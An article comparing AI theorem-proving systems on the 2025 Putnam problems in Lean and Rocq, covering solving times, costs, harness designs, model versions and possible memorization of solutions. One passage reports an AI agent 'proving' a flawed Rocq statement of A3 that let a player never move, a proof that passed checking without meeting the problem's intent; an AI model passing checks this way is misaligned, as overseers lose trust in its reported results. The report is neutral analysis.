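Seed-Prover 1.5 failed to prove A5 under these settings in the run that ByteDance reported, but that result does not show how often the system would fail if it tried again. Numina-Lean-Agent proved A5 from the same formal statement within weeks, so the problem was not beyond all provers of the time. Later systems proved it much faster: Li and colleagues list 235 minutes for MerLean-Prover, and *LEAP* (2026) lists 122 minutes for its own system. Because these are different systems, their times do not show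 how much longer Seed-Prover 1.5 would have needed.

Its training results suggest a possible weakness on long proof attempts. The Lean prover improved during training on attempts that ran to tens of thousands of tokens, but its average scores on attempts between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens stayed negative. A proof earned +1 and a failure −1, so it still failed more often than it succeeded at that length. Splitting a theorem into lemmas is meant to avoid such long attempts, but that works only if the lemmas are much easier than the theorem.

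### Is combinatorics the problem?

A5 is a combinatorics problem about which patterns of rises and falls are most common among the permutations of the numbers from 1 to n. The one 2025 IMO problem that Seed-Prover 1.5 failed to solve was also combinatorial, according to Axiom Math.

Lean users were discussing AI's difficulties with combinatorics well before the exam. Chang (2025), in *Do AI Models Struggle with Combinatorics?*, asked about AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, after it failed on both combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggested that the trouble may start with translating the problem statement into Lean. A number theory question usually has one natural translation, but a question about a frog crossing a board with hidden bombs requires several design decisions, some of which could make the proof much more awkward. Mathlib also contains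 many results about common divisors but may contain nothing useful for the frog problem.

David Wärn attributed this to a prover having too many possible definitions to search through. In one algebra problem from the same IMO, the intermediate steps were all equations built from the same few ingredients. But in one of the combinatorics problems, the prover had to invent a definition of "state" and show that a sequence passes through only finitely many states. It might need a lot of work to find out whether that definition was the right one.

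Others questioned whether Lean was to blame. Zgonnik (2025) asked in *combinatorics in mathlib* why Lean was bad at combinatorics. Kim Morrison replied that AI systems were bad at olympiad combinatorics in Lean, which did not mean that combinatorics was hard to do in Lean. Joseph Myers had written Lean solutions to both 2024 IMO problems that AlphaProof could not solve. He agreed that the gap between an informal solution and a Lean proof seemed larger in combinatorics than in algebra or number theory, and thought this might favor systems that write an informal solution first. Seed-Prover 1.5 does this but still failed to solve A5.

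The subject came up again in Zheng's thread, where Myers was struck by the 16.5 hours that Seed-Prover 1.5 had spent on the first IMO problem. He took this as a sign that some kinds of combinatorics are difficult in Lean, but could not tell whether they were difficult in general or only for AI. Zheng Yuan blamed a shortage of good training data, since combinatorics problems are hard to produce in quantity and easy to mistranslate. He also thought that Mathlib's combinatorics tools had some problems.

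These explanations may apply to A5, but they don't account for why Seed-Prover 1.5 failed on it while solving other combinatorics problems quickly. A3 involves legal moves, previously used strings and a winning strategy, so it seems at least as awkward to state in Lean as A5's question about permutations. B4 is a counting problem about matrices of whole numbers. The system solved each of these two in about two hours.

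## Numina-Lean-Agent: all twelve without parallel work, and 34 hours on one problem

On 20 January 2026, Junqi Liu announced on the Lean forum that Numina-Lean-Agent had proved all twelve problems, including A5, which Seed-Prover 1.5 never solved. A5 took 34 hours, longer than the other eleven problems combined. Liu's team comes from several universities and Project Numina, a group that develops open-source AI for mathematics. Its system did one thing at a time instead of running many attempts at once, so its times reflect total work more closely than those of AxiomProver or Seed-Prover 1.5.

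The team published a program that connects commercial language models to Lean, and did not train a model of its own. Anyone who pays for access to the commercial models can run the program. In the thread Liu opened, Patrick Massot asked what "open source" means for a system that relies on Claude, Gemini or GPT. Another user replied that the term normally covers only the code in the repository.

### The agent and its tools

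The main model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for software development, which lets the model read and edit files and run commands. Liu and colleagues added four sets of tools, and Claude chooses which to use and when.

The first set lets Claude work in Lean much as a person does, looking up what remains to be proved at any line of a file, compiling short pieces of code, and reading the error messages. The second is LeanDex, a search engine for theorems in Mathlib and other Lean libraries. It accepts questions in ordinary language, while Loogle, an older search tool, requires queries in a strict format. The third, called the discussion partner, lets Claude ask other language models for ideas when it is stuck.

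The fourth is the informal prover, which writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose for Claude to turn into Lean. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro as both a generator, which writes the proof, and a verifier, which looks for mistakes. The verifier checks each draft three times. If any check rejects the draft, the generator revises it using the verifier's comments. This continues until a draft passes all three checks or the generator has had twenty tries.

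If the verifier misses the error in a flawed proof one time in five, three independent checks would all miss it less than one time in a hundred. But if the verifier also wrongly rejects a correct proof one time in five, that proof would pass all three checks only about half the time. The checks are not independent, because the same model makes them all and may miss the same error each time. Lean catches such errors later, so a flawed draft wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem.

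One of the Lean tools can test several short continuations of a proof at once, so the system may not have worked strictly in sequence. That is still very little parallel work compared with ByteDance's use of many chips per problem.

### Where the 65 hours went

The minutes and line counts below come from Liu and colleagues. The last column gives the simplest of their three setups that solved each problem.

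| Problem | Minutes | Lines of Lean | Simplest setup that worked |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A1 | 97 | 365 | No informal prover |
| A2 | 30 | 401 | No informal prover |
| A3 | 44 | 422 | Informal prover |
| A4 | 169 | 605 | No informal prover |
| A5 | 2,040 | 3,263 | Informal prover and subagent |
| A6 | 89 | 835 | Informal prover |
| B1 | 55 | 328 | Informal prover |
| B2 | 142 | 690 | Informal prover |
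| B3 | 30 | 292 | No informal prover |
| B4 | 308 | 648 | Informal prover |
| B5 | 88 | 929 | Informal prover |
| B6 | 797 | 1,820 | Informal prover |
| **Total** | **3,889** | **10,598** | |

A5 and B6 took 73% of the time, while the other ten problems averaged an hour and three quarters each. A5 and B6 also have the longest proofs, but length explains only part of the difference. The system produced about five lines of finished proof per minute on the other ten, but fewer than two on A5 and B6. Much of the time on those two must have gone into work that does not appear in the final files.

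The reported costs are divided among the problems in nearly the same way as the times. Liu and colleagues give about $1,000 for A5, $300 for B6 and $50 for each of the others. A5 and B6 therefore account for 72% of the $1,800 total. The hourly cost is about $29 for A5, $23 for B6 and $29 for the other ten combined. One would expect a fairly steady hourly rate from a system that does one thing at a time, and this supports treating the minutes as a rough measure of work.

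The $50 figure cannot be right for every problem it covers. At $29 an hour, A2 would have cost about $15 and B4 about $150. Liu and colleagues say the amounts show relative effort rather than exact costs.

The team added up these costs after finishing the proofs, so A5 has the largest figure simply because it took the longest to prove. To measure the effect of spending more, the team would have had to set several spending limits beforehand and run the system on every problem under each one.

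If the team had started a separate copy of the system on each problem as soon as the problem was released, the copies would have solved nine of the twelve by AxiomProver's deadline. The other three were A5, B4 and B6, which AxiomProver also solved late. A single copy working on one problem at a time, in the best possible order, would have solved seven.

On average, Numina-Lean-Agent took 13.5 hours on AxiomProver's four late problems and 82 minutes on the other eight. This gap is better evidence than Seed-Prover 1.5's times that the late problems were harder, although A6, one of the four, took only 89 minutes. The time for A5, 2,040 minutes, is exactly 34 hours, so it may be an estimate.

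### Eleven problems with written proofs

Liu and colleagues tested what the informal prover contributed by running the agent without it. The agent solved only A1, A2, A4 and B3, compared with every problem except A5 when it had the informal prover.

Extra hours alone probably would not have produced the same gain. With the informal prover, A3 and B1 took 44 and 55 minutes, less than A1 or A4, yet the agent solved neither without it. A3, the game on strings of digits, depends almost entirely on finding Bob's pairing strategy, after which the agent mostly has to check cases. An agent that lacks the strategy can write Lean code for days and get no closer to a proof. But Liu and colleagues do not say how long the agent worked on the eight problems it failed to solve, so a much longer run might have solved some of them.

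*Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that first drafts a plan of definitions and lemmas and then proves them in Lean. It solved eleven of the twelve problems, again all except A5. On seven, it worked directly from the formal statement. These were the four that Numina-Lean-Agent solved without its informal prover, plus A6, B2 and B5, so those three can also be solved without a written proof. On A3, B1, B4 and B6, where Numina-Lean-Agent also used its informal prover, Goedel-Architect's developers supplied written proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro to start the plan.

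A written proof is little help to a model that cannot correct its Lean code. In *LEAP*, researchers from Google and the University of California, Los Angeles gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct written proofs of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model made 128 separate attempts to translate each proof into Lean. It succeeded on 20% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half, the same as without the written proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent could compile its code, read the errors and try to fix them.

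The choice of model matters too. *LEAP* also tested Numina's program on those 60 problems with two main models, allowing two attempts per problem. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model and Gemini as its discussion partner, the program solved 77% of the easier half and 43% of the harder half. With Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, it solved 43% and 23%. Part of the difference may come from Claude having a second model to consult.

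With a stronger model, the extra tools may add little. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, ran Numina's program with the later Claude Fable 5 on 100 software-verification tasks in Lean. It solved 86 for $2,011, while Claude Code with the same model and none of Numina's tools solved 96 for $157. The comparison is not fair, because Claude Code could make up to eight separate attempts per task, while Numina's program made one attempt of up to ten rounds. The informal prover may also have helped less with proofs about software than it would with competition problems.

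### A lemma of its own

A5 concerns the rises and falls in a permutation. With three numbers, only 1, 2, 3 rises twice, but both 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 rise and then fall. Patterns that alternate between rises and falls are also the most common for longer permutations. Proving this was the main difficulty, and Liu and colleagues report that the model repeatedly got stuck on it in several earlier experiments.

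Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had too much text to work with. An agent that has worked for hours accumulates drafts, error messages and abandoned ideas, and they had noticed that when this text grows very long, the model follows instructions less well and struggles to stay on one goal. On A5, they therefore had a subagent work on the difficult lemma separately from the rest of the proof. The subagent asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for an informal hint and tried to turn it into Lean, and it could repeat these two steps until Lean accepted the lemma.

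This changed several things at once. The subagent made a fresh start on the lemma with less text around it, received ideas from another company's model, and could keep requesting new hints. Any one of these changes might have been enough. The run also lasted 34 hours, far longer than any other. Liu and colleagues do not report running the earlier setup for 34 hours, or the new one for only five, so it is unclear how much the extra time contributed.

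It is also unclear whether the team or the agent changed the method. When Joseph Myers asked on the forum, Liu answered that the team was not involved in the proof process, and that the agent decided to separate the lemma and create a new Lean file for it. The paper, however, presents the subagent as a strategy that the team adopted after the earlier failures. Both accounts can be true if the team made it possible to hand off part of a proof and the agent then chose which part. In that case, people influenced the method but supplied none of the mathematics.

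Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the 34 hours include the experiments that got stuck. If those experiments are excluded, the system took longer on A5 than the table shows. AxiomProver's 518 minutes on the same problem may also leave out failed attempts.

The team saw a clearer case of this outside the Putnam, while working with the agent to translate a research paper into Lean. The agent failed completely on one step because it could not convert between the real numbers and the nonnegative real numbers, which Lean treats as separate types. The mathematics was not the difficulty. After the team rearranged the work to handle the conversions in advance, the agent finished the proof.

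### Revising a proof or starting again

For B4, the counting problem about matrices, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of using the informal prover. In one, the generator revised the same proof in response to the verifier's comments. In the other, it wrote a new proof each time without seeing the previous ones. Both had the same limit on total model calls. Revising led to a complete Lean proof in five rounds, while starting over had not led to one after ten.

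A simple calculation shows why revising can do so much better than starting over. Suppose a proof has four difficult steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. A fresh draft is completely correct one time in sixteen, so ten fresh drafts have about a 48% chance of including a correct one. If the verifier identifies the wrong steps and the generator retries only those, the chance that all four are right after five drafts is about 88%. A real verifier is less reliable than this, and a revision can spoil a correct step.

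The test covers one problem and apparently one run of each version. If each fresh proof had a 10% chance of success, all ten would still fail about a third of the time, so bad luck could explain the result.

A larger test in *LEAP* supports the same conclusion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 30 easier olympiad-style problems, the model solved 20% with 128 separate attempts at a Lean proof, and 37% with a single attempt revised up to twenty times using Lean's error messages. But revising helps only if the model can use the feedback, and Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, did slightly worse with revisions, at 7% compared with 10%.

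More computers cannot speed up a chain of revisions, and parallel attempts may resemble one another. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.6 directed 141 subagents, many of them working in parallel. The run cost an estimated $1,760, close to Numina-Lean-Agent's total, but solved only ten problems. The two it missed, A5 and B6, were the two that took Numina-Lean-Agent longest. Dozens of subagents worked on B6, and many ran into the same mathematical difficulty without trying a fundamentally new approach. The Rocq proof checker may also have made these problems harder than they were in Lean.

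### Aristotle's ten problems

Liu and colleagues credit Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, with ten problems. *LEAP* reports a separate test, in which Aristotle had two attempts at each problem and solved nine.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes listed by Liu and colleagues | 30 | 60 | 30 | 180 | – | 60 | 150 | 25 | 40 | – | 420 | 180 |
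| Solved in the test by *LEAP* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Aristotle works very differently from Numina-Lean-Agent. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a highly parallel search that builds a proof a few lines of Lean at a time. At each point, a model suggests next steps, and Lean shows what each would leave to prove. A step that splits the goal into several parts succeeds only if every part does, so the search starts with the part that looks hardest. A separate system writes informal proofs and divides them into lemmas for the search to attempt.

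For large runs, Harmonic can also retrain Aristotle on its own attempts at a problem before it tries again, so extra time improves the prover as well as extending the search. It is unknown whether anyone used this feature on the Putnam problems.

The origin of the listed times is unclear. Liu and colleagues cite only one publication about Aristotle, the Harmonic Team's paper, published in October 2025, two months before the exam. Harmonic does not appear to have published times for the 2025 Putnam.

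Someone outside Harmonic could have measured Aristotle's times. Kudryashov's *Discussion thread for Aristotle API* (2025) shows that Harmonic began letting outside users send Lean files to Aristotle over the internet in October 2025. Times measured this way may include delays caused by other users' requests. One participant in the thread reported that a job had stayed at 87% for several minutes, and Harmonic's Vikram Shanker mentioned that a handful of users had just sent massive requests. All the times in the list are multiples of five minutes, so whoever recorded them probably rounded.

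The two sets of results differ on three problems. Liu and colleagues list B5 and B6 as solved and B4 as unsolved, while in the *LEAP* test Aristotle solved B4 but not B5 or B6. The tests may have used different versions of Aristotle, Lean statements or time limits. Chance could also explain the difference, since a prover that solves a hard problem half the time will fail both of two attempts one time in four. A5 is the only problem that Aristotle solved in neither test.

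## The same problems with 2026 models

Numina-Lean-Agent took 65 hours to prove the twelve problems in January 2026, including 34 hours on A5. By May, MerLean-Prover had proved all twelve in 13 hours, with less than four on A5. In October, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported work at Meta in which a single model finished the set in under five hours. The speed-up could be due to better models, better programs around them, more work done in parallel, or the newer models having seen solutions in training.

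### MerLean-Prover: a plan that changes after failures

Li and colleagues used an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and wrote a harness for it, which is a program that gives the model tools, memory and a control loop. The harness keeps a written proof plan that lists statements, each with a short proof sketch, the earlier statements it depends on, and its current status. The list includes the theorem itself in its exact Lean wording, so that the harness can compare the finished proof with it.

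The harness calls the model in three roles. The planner writes and revises the plan. The Lean writer takes one statement at a time and edits the code until it compiles or the allowed tries run out. The checker answers a single yes-or-no question about the others' output without seeing the reasoning behind it, and it cannot change anything.

A failed attempt can mean that a statement is false, that it is too large a step, or that the Lean writer should try again. When the code still has gaps, the checker first decides whether the statement is true, and then whether to split it into smaller ones. If the statement is true and small enough, the Lean writer tries again. Otherwise the planner revises the plan, and the harness reopens everything that depended on the changed statement and restarts from the top of the list. Code that compiles without gaps is instead checked for whether it still proves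 the statement in the plan.

Li and colleagues trace this process on a theorem of Burnside about permutation groups. The first plan had six statements. The Lean writer produced code for one of them that compiled, but the checker found that it proved too little. The planner corrected the statement and added a helper lemma. The Lean writer ran out of tries on the helper, so the planner split it, and some of the pieces needed splitting too. The checker also caught a lemma that was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The final plan had 32 statements, and the proof took 3 hours and 12 minutes.

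Li and colleagues compare how many minutes MerLean-Prover and four earlier systems took on the Putnam problems. The table below takes AxiomProver's times from Axiom Math's repository, which corrects two of their entries. It also adds the times that *LEAP* reports for its own system, which also solved all twelve problems.

| Problem | Aristotle | Seed-Prover 1.5 | AxiomProver | Numina-Lean-Agent | MerLean-Prover | LEAP |
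|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | 30 | 60 | 110 | 97 | 27 | 13 |
| A2 | 60 | 30 | 185 | 30 | 31 | 59 |
| A3 | 30 | 120 | 165 | 44 | 44 | 34 |
| A4 | 180 | 240 | 107 | 169 | 38 | 61 |
| A5 | – | – | 518 | 2,040 | 235 | 122 |
| A6 | 60 | 240 | 259 | 89 | 25 | 90 |
| B1 | 150 | 540 | 270 | 55 | 161 | 113 |
| B2 | 25 | 360 | 65 | 142 | 55 | 33 |
| B3 | 40 | 30 | 43 | 30 | 16 | 70 |
| B4 | – | 120 | 112 | 308 | 53 | 61 |
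| B5 | 420 | 240 | 354 | 88 | 43 | 61 |
| B6 | 180 | 180 | 494 | 797 | 61 | 105 |
| **Total** | **1,175** | **2,160** | **2,682** | **3,889** | **789** | **822** |

Solving times fell most on the slowest problems. Numina-Lean-Agent spent 2,837 minutes on A5 and B6 together, and MerLean-Prover spent 296, about a tenth as long. On the other ten problems, the total fell by about half, from 1,052 minutes to 493. Part of this difference is a selection effect. The two slowest problems in any run are probably slow partly through bad luck, so the same system would likely be faster on them in a second run. Luck is a poor explanation for the time spent on A5, though, because Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 had failed to solve it and it was also AxiomProver's slowest problem.

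Three of the four late problems no longer took unusually long. MerLean-Prover averaged 46 minutes on A6, B4 and B6, slightly less than its 52-minute average on the eight problems that AxiomProver solved by the deadline. MerLean-Prover's second-longest time was on B1, which had taken Numina-Lean-Agent only 55 minutes.

MerLean-Prover would have met AxiomProver's deadline on all twelve problems if Li and colleagues had had Lean statements ready and had started a separate copy on each problem as it came out. Run the same way, LEAP would have finished within the students' three-hour sessions, since its longest listed time is 122 minutes. But LEAP needed two runs to prove A5, and the 122 minutes may cover only the successful run.

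MerLean-Prover also came close to failing on A5. It took 235 minutes, five short of the four-hour limit that Li and colleagues set for each problem by default. They state no other limit for the Putnam. When they ran the prover repeatedly on other theorems, its times varied by far more than five minutes, so another attempt at A5 could easily have run out of time.

The cost probably fell by a smaller proportion than the time did. Li and colleagues give no costs for the Putnam runs, but their ten successful proofs of graduate-level theorems cost about $59 an hour. At that rate, the twelve Putnam problems would have cost around $780, a little under half of Numina-Lean-Agent's $1,800, though they took only a fifth of the hours.

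### h1: one model and a spending limit

MerLean-Prover has a preset procedure for planning, checking and splitting a proof. Moalla and colleagues asked whether a strong model needs one. Their harness, h1, gives a model one Lean file to edit and leaves the approach to the model. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and what remains to be proved. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code.

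When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, SafeVerify checks the result against the original statement. If the proof fails, a separate call to a language model summarizes what compiled, what went wrong and which lemmas were useful. The model then continues from the current file with this summary in place of the full history. The cycle repeats until SafeVerify accepts a proof or the run reaches its spending limit. Some runs also ended because Lean repeatedly failed or the researchers judged further spending unreasonable.

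Much of the prompt is about not giving up. It cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. The instructions for the summary forbid calling a problem impossible or too hard, because the model would treat that claim as established and stop trying.

The table shows h1's results on the 2025 exam. Moalla and colleagues give average costs per problem for the runs on PutnamBench's statements, so the table lists those averages multiplied by twelve. All costs include unsuccessful work.

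| Model in h1 | Lean statements | Solved | Total cost | Total minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same as Numina-Lean-Agent | 7 | $1,429 | 6,122 |
| GPT-5.2 | Same as Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | $565 | 9,636 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | PutnamBench | 11 | $312 | 694 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, up to four attempts | PutnamBench | 12 | $1,270 | 2,150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | PutnamBench | 12 | $94 | 792 |
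| Gemini 3.1 Pro | PutnamBench | 12 | $85 | 608 |
| GPT-5.5 | PutnamBench | 12 | $82 | 278 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems with one run each. A5 cost $81.52, less than twice the $44 average for the other eleven. With Numina-Lean-Agent, A5 had cost about $1,000, more than the other eleven problems together. That $1,000 was an approximate cost, although Moalla and colleagues describe it as a budget.

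GPT-5.2 had also supplied the hints for Numina-Lean-Agent's proof of A5. Since GPT-5.2 can prove A5 by itself, those hints may have mattered more than giving the difficult lemma to a subagent.

The GPT-5.2 run, which used a newer harness with a model from the end of 2025, was cheap but slow. Its times on the twelve problems total 161 hours, compared with 65 for Numina-Lean-Agent. Moalla and colleagues suggest that Numina's models may have been faster.

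Opus 4.5, the main model in Numina-Lean-Agent, solved seven problems in h1 without help from any other model. It had solved four in Numina's program without the informal prover. Moalla and colleagues attribute the difference to h1 having better tools and not letting the model stop early. But their run took 102 hours and cost $1,429, so h1 may also have had more time.

### Two runs that fell short

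Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026) set a tight budget of $100 per problem in *MechMath*. Two of them, Junqi Liu and Lihong Zhi, had also worked on Numina-Lean-Agent. MechMath uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write an informal proof, translate it into Lean and correct the errors. If errors remain after a few rounds, a tool called the Sorrifier replaces the faulty parts with `sorry`.

One mistake near the top of a Lean file can cause dozens of errors in correct code further down, so the Sorrifier removes only the innermost faulty step, recompiles the file, and repeats this until Lean accepts what is left. Each remaining `sorry` becomes a separate problem, handled the same way. If the model judges that the statement at a gap is false and so cannot be proved, it revises the larger proof instead.

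In its "easy" mode, MechMath solved nine problems and missed A5, B1 and B6. The "hard" mode, which adds a search for the right Mathlib names and a second diagnosis of why a proof step failed, solved eleven, all except A5.

*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* describes a run with a different handicap, the use of Rocq, a proof checker that has received much less attention from AI developers than Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 worked for about three days from a short prompt asking for a team of a mathematician, a computer scientist, an expert in formal verification and a devil's advocate. People stepped in only to resume the work after crashes and usage limits. The table lists the times of the run's ten accepted proofs beside MechMath's results.

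| Problem | MechMath, easy mode | MechMath, hard mode | Opus 4.6 in Rocq, time since start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | 18 min, $1.53 | 21 min, $4.21 | 51 min |
| A2 | 45 min, $4.89 | 179 min, $29.00 | 1 h 33 min |
| A3 | 106 min, $11.60 | 108 min, $19.50 | 1 h 7 min |
| A4 | 114 min, $19.90 | 64 min, $10.50 | 4 h 58 min |
| A5 | – | – | – |
| A6 | 79 min, $5.48 | 82 min, $4.91 | 19 h 56 min |
| B1 | – | 132 min, $29.80 | 1 h 48 min |
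| B2 | 41 min, $5.78 | 41 min, $3.72 | 5 h 13 min |
| B3 | 57 min, $7.40 | 148 min, $15.40 | 15 h 21 min |
| B4 | 41 min, $7.69 | 126 min, $20.10 | 3 h 46 min |
| B5 | 104 min, $25.60 | 258 min, $57.00 | 46 h 1 min |
| B6 | – | 93 min, $9.01 | – |

MechMath's results on B6 show that a failure does not always mean the budget was too small. The easy mode failed with a limit of $100, while the hard mode succeeded for $9.01. The hard mode's extra tools may explain the success, or its run may have started with a better idea. On A2, however, the extra tools raised the cost from $4.89 to $29.

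A5 remained unsolved in both modes. Qiu and colleagues give the spending limit for it as $100 in one place and $300 in another, and say they could not afford more attempts. GPT-5.2's proof in h1 cost $81.52, which is under both limits, although MechMath used a different model and harness.

The Rocq times count from the start of the whole experiment and include pauses. The system worked for only 17.7 of the 51.6 hours. It was paused the rest of the time because of usage limits and because the researchers were away. B5's time of 46 hours is therefore not comparable to MerLean-Prover's 43 minutes.

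One of the ten Rocq proofs also proved a flawed statement. The first Rocq version of A3 allowed a strategy that never makes a move, which let the agent "prove" that Bob wins. In a later session, the agent spent about nine hours on a stricter version before concluding that the formulation was flawed. The researchers then pointed it to AxiomProver's formal statement, which requires each player to make a legal move. The agent translated that statement and proved it in about an hour. It had therefore proved nine of the problems as the exam intended them within the original three days.

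### Stronger models

h1 offers the best evidence about models, because Moalla and colleagues kept the harness nearly the same while they changed the model. The three versions of Claude Opus also have the same price per token. Opus 4.5 solved seven problems for $1,429, Opus 4.7 solved eleven for $312, and Opus 4.8 solved all twelve for $94.

The two GPT models differ even more. GPT-5.2 took 9,636 minutes and GPT-5.5 took 278, about 35 times less. Most of the saving came from using fewer tokens. GPT-5.5 costs between 2.1 and 2.9 times as much as GPT-5.2, depending on the type of token. At GPT-5.2's prices, the $82 GPT-5.5 run would have cost between $29 and $38, which is 15 to 20 times less than GPT-5.2's $565. The remaining factor of about two probably reflects faster processing of each token, which has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

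The older and newer models in these comparisons worked from different Lean statements, so some of the gain could come from easier wording. Wording seems very unlikely to explain a factor of 15 across a whole exam, but nobody has run GPT-5.5 on the older statements to check.

Weaker models proved less in the same systems. Qiu and colleagues tried six models in MechMath on A1 to A4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.5 model solved all four problems, while DeepSeek 3.2, Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 solved one each. Li and colleagues tried the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in MerLean-Prover on four graduate-level theorems. In twelve hours, it failed to prove two that Opus 4.7 had proved in less than four hours.

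### Better harnesses

Several teams used Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same exam, and their results show how much the harness can matter. *LEAP* reports that without a harness, the model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. Hilbert, an older harness that pairs a general model with one trained to write Lean, solved only B3 with Gemini under Qiu and colleagues' budget. It solved A2, A3, A4 and B6 when LEAP's developers allowed up to seven days per run. MechMath solved eleven problems, and LEAP and h1 each solved all twelve.

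h1 was the fastest of these, at 608 minutes against 822 for LEAP, although LEAP's design is far more elaborate. So what a model of this strength seems to need most is a way to check its work and keep correcting it. A test by Qiu and colleagues supports this. They gave Gemini 128 calls for each of A1 to A4. Writing a new Lean proof each time solved none of the four problems. Repeatedly correcting the same proof solved three. MechMath's method of cutting out the faulty parts solved all four, and it reduced the time for A4 from 518 minutes to 114.

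Small flaws in a harness can waste a lot of work. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another simple harness, which makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each error. On a Putnam problem from 1972, Gemini 3 Flash compiled 287 versions of the proof in AxProverBase without success, at a cost of $20. In 175 of them, it tried to load a part of Mathlib that Lean could not find. In h1, the file already loads all of Mathlib, and the same model solved the problem with 20 small edits for 15 cents.

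Li and colleagues conclude that harness design is a central factor alongside the model. Moalla and colleagues agree that tools matter but doubt that researchers need to prescribe a plan. The Putnam results with Opus 4.7 give little reason to prefer either view. MerLean-Prover solved twelve problems in 789 minutes, while h1 solved eleven in 694 minutes and needed further attempts for the remaining one.

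MerLean-Prover and h1 differed more on the Burnside theorem. MerLean-Prover proved it with Opus 4.7 by splitting the proof into 32 statements. All eleven of h1's attempts with the same model failed, after a total of 255 hours and $6,000. The planned decomposition clearly helped, but h1 later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol without changing its basic loop. A good plan can make up for a weaker model on a particular problem, but that advantage may disappear with the next model.

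### More parallel work

Parallel work explains little of the speed-up. MerLean-Prover works through its plan one statement at a time, and h1 runs a single sequence of edits. Each is faster with a 2026 model than AxiomProver and Seed-Prover 1.5 were on the same exam, even though ByteDance had Seed-Prover do more work in parallel to get its proofs sooner.

The Rocq run was the most parallel of the 2026 runs. The main agent started four teams with three problems each. This led to a quick start, with four problems accepted within two hours and seven within about five hours. The parallelism did not help with A5 or B6, which together used around 800 million of the run's 1.9 billion tokens.

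Parallel work could still shorten the time to a proof. MechMath tends to split a proof into many independent lemmas, and separate workers could each prove one. Moalla and colleagues also expect several agents working together to finish sooner than their single model.

### Could the models have seen the solutions?

With web search turned off, a model could still reproduce a published solution or Lean proof it had learned in training instead of finding its own. Even remembering only the idea behind a proof, such as Bob's strategy in A3, would let it skip the hardest part.

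Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect, because AI companies do not disclose their training data. They rely on release dates where they can. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out before the problems or their solutions were available, so GPT-5.2's twelve proofs are among the least likely in the set to rely on memorized solutions. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out later, so some of the drop from 9,636 minutes to 278 could come from memorization.

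Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most useful case for judging whether newer models are faster because they were exposed to the solutions in training. Qiu and colleagues point out that Google released it in February 2026 but gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, eleven months before the exam. It solved all twelve problems in 608 minutes in h1, less than a sixth of Numina-Lean-Agent's time. If the cutoff is accurate, most of the improvement over the January 2026 results did not require exposure to the solutions. The Rocq team makes a similar argument for Opus 4.6, whose cutoff it gives as May 2025.

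A model's cutoff date does not guarantee that later problems were absent from its training data, because the date usually describes the main body of training text and a company may use newer material in later stages. Moalla and colleagues likewise warn that release dates do not establish what a model learned from. A problem set newer than the model is a safer test.

### The 2026 olympiad

The six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad provided such a test in July 2026. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their AI models. Xiaohongshu said these were the first under the olympiad's official judging. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The companies sent their solutions to the organizers for grading, so these results did not depend on Lean.

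AxiomProver and h1 each proved all six problems in Lean. Moalla and colleagues list a total of 1,496 minutes for AxiomProver, about 249 per problem. That is slightly more than its average of 224 on the 2025 Putnam, but the olympiad problems may have been harder to prove in Lean, and it is unclear whether Axiom Math measured both sets of times the same way.

h1 solved the six problems with two different models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, the day before the olympiad began, so the model could not have learned from published solutions. It needed 285 minutes and about $50 when h1 summarized its progress at least every 50 turns, and 160 minutes and $48 when the limit was 200. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released five months earlier, needed 2,005 minutes and $326. On problems that neither model could have seen, the newer one was 7 to 13 times faster in the same harness. Exposure to solutions may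 have helped some models on the Putnam, but gains of this size are possible without it.

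## Problem A5 and the other late problems

A5, one of the four late problems (A5, A6, B4 and B6), took AxiomProver, Numina-Lean-Agent, MerLean-Prover and LEAP longer than any other problem. Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5, Goedel-Architect and MechMath did not solve it. The mathematics of the four problems gives some idea of whether the provers spent their time looking for a proof or getting Lean to accept one.

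### A5: ups and downs

Any ordering of the numbers from 1 to n has a pattern of steps up and down. For example, the order 2, 4, 1, 3 has the pattern up-down-up. The task in A5 is to find which patterns fit the most orderings.

For n = 4 there are 24 orderings and eight patterns. Four of the patterns start with a step up:

| Pattern | Number of orderings |
|---|---:|
| up-up-up | 1 |
| up-up-down | 3 |
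| up-down-down | 3 |
| up-down-up | 5 |

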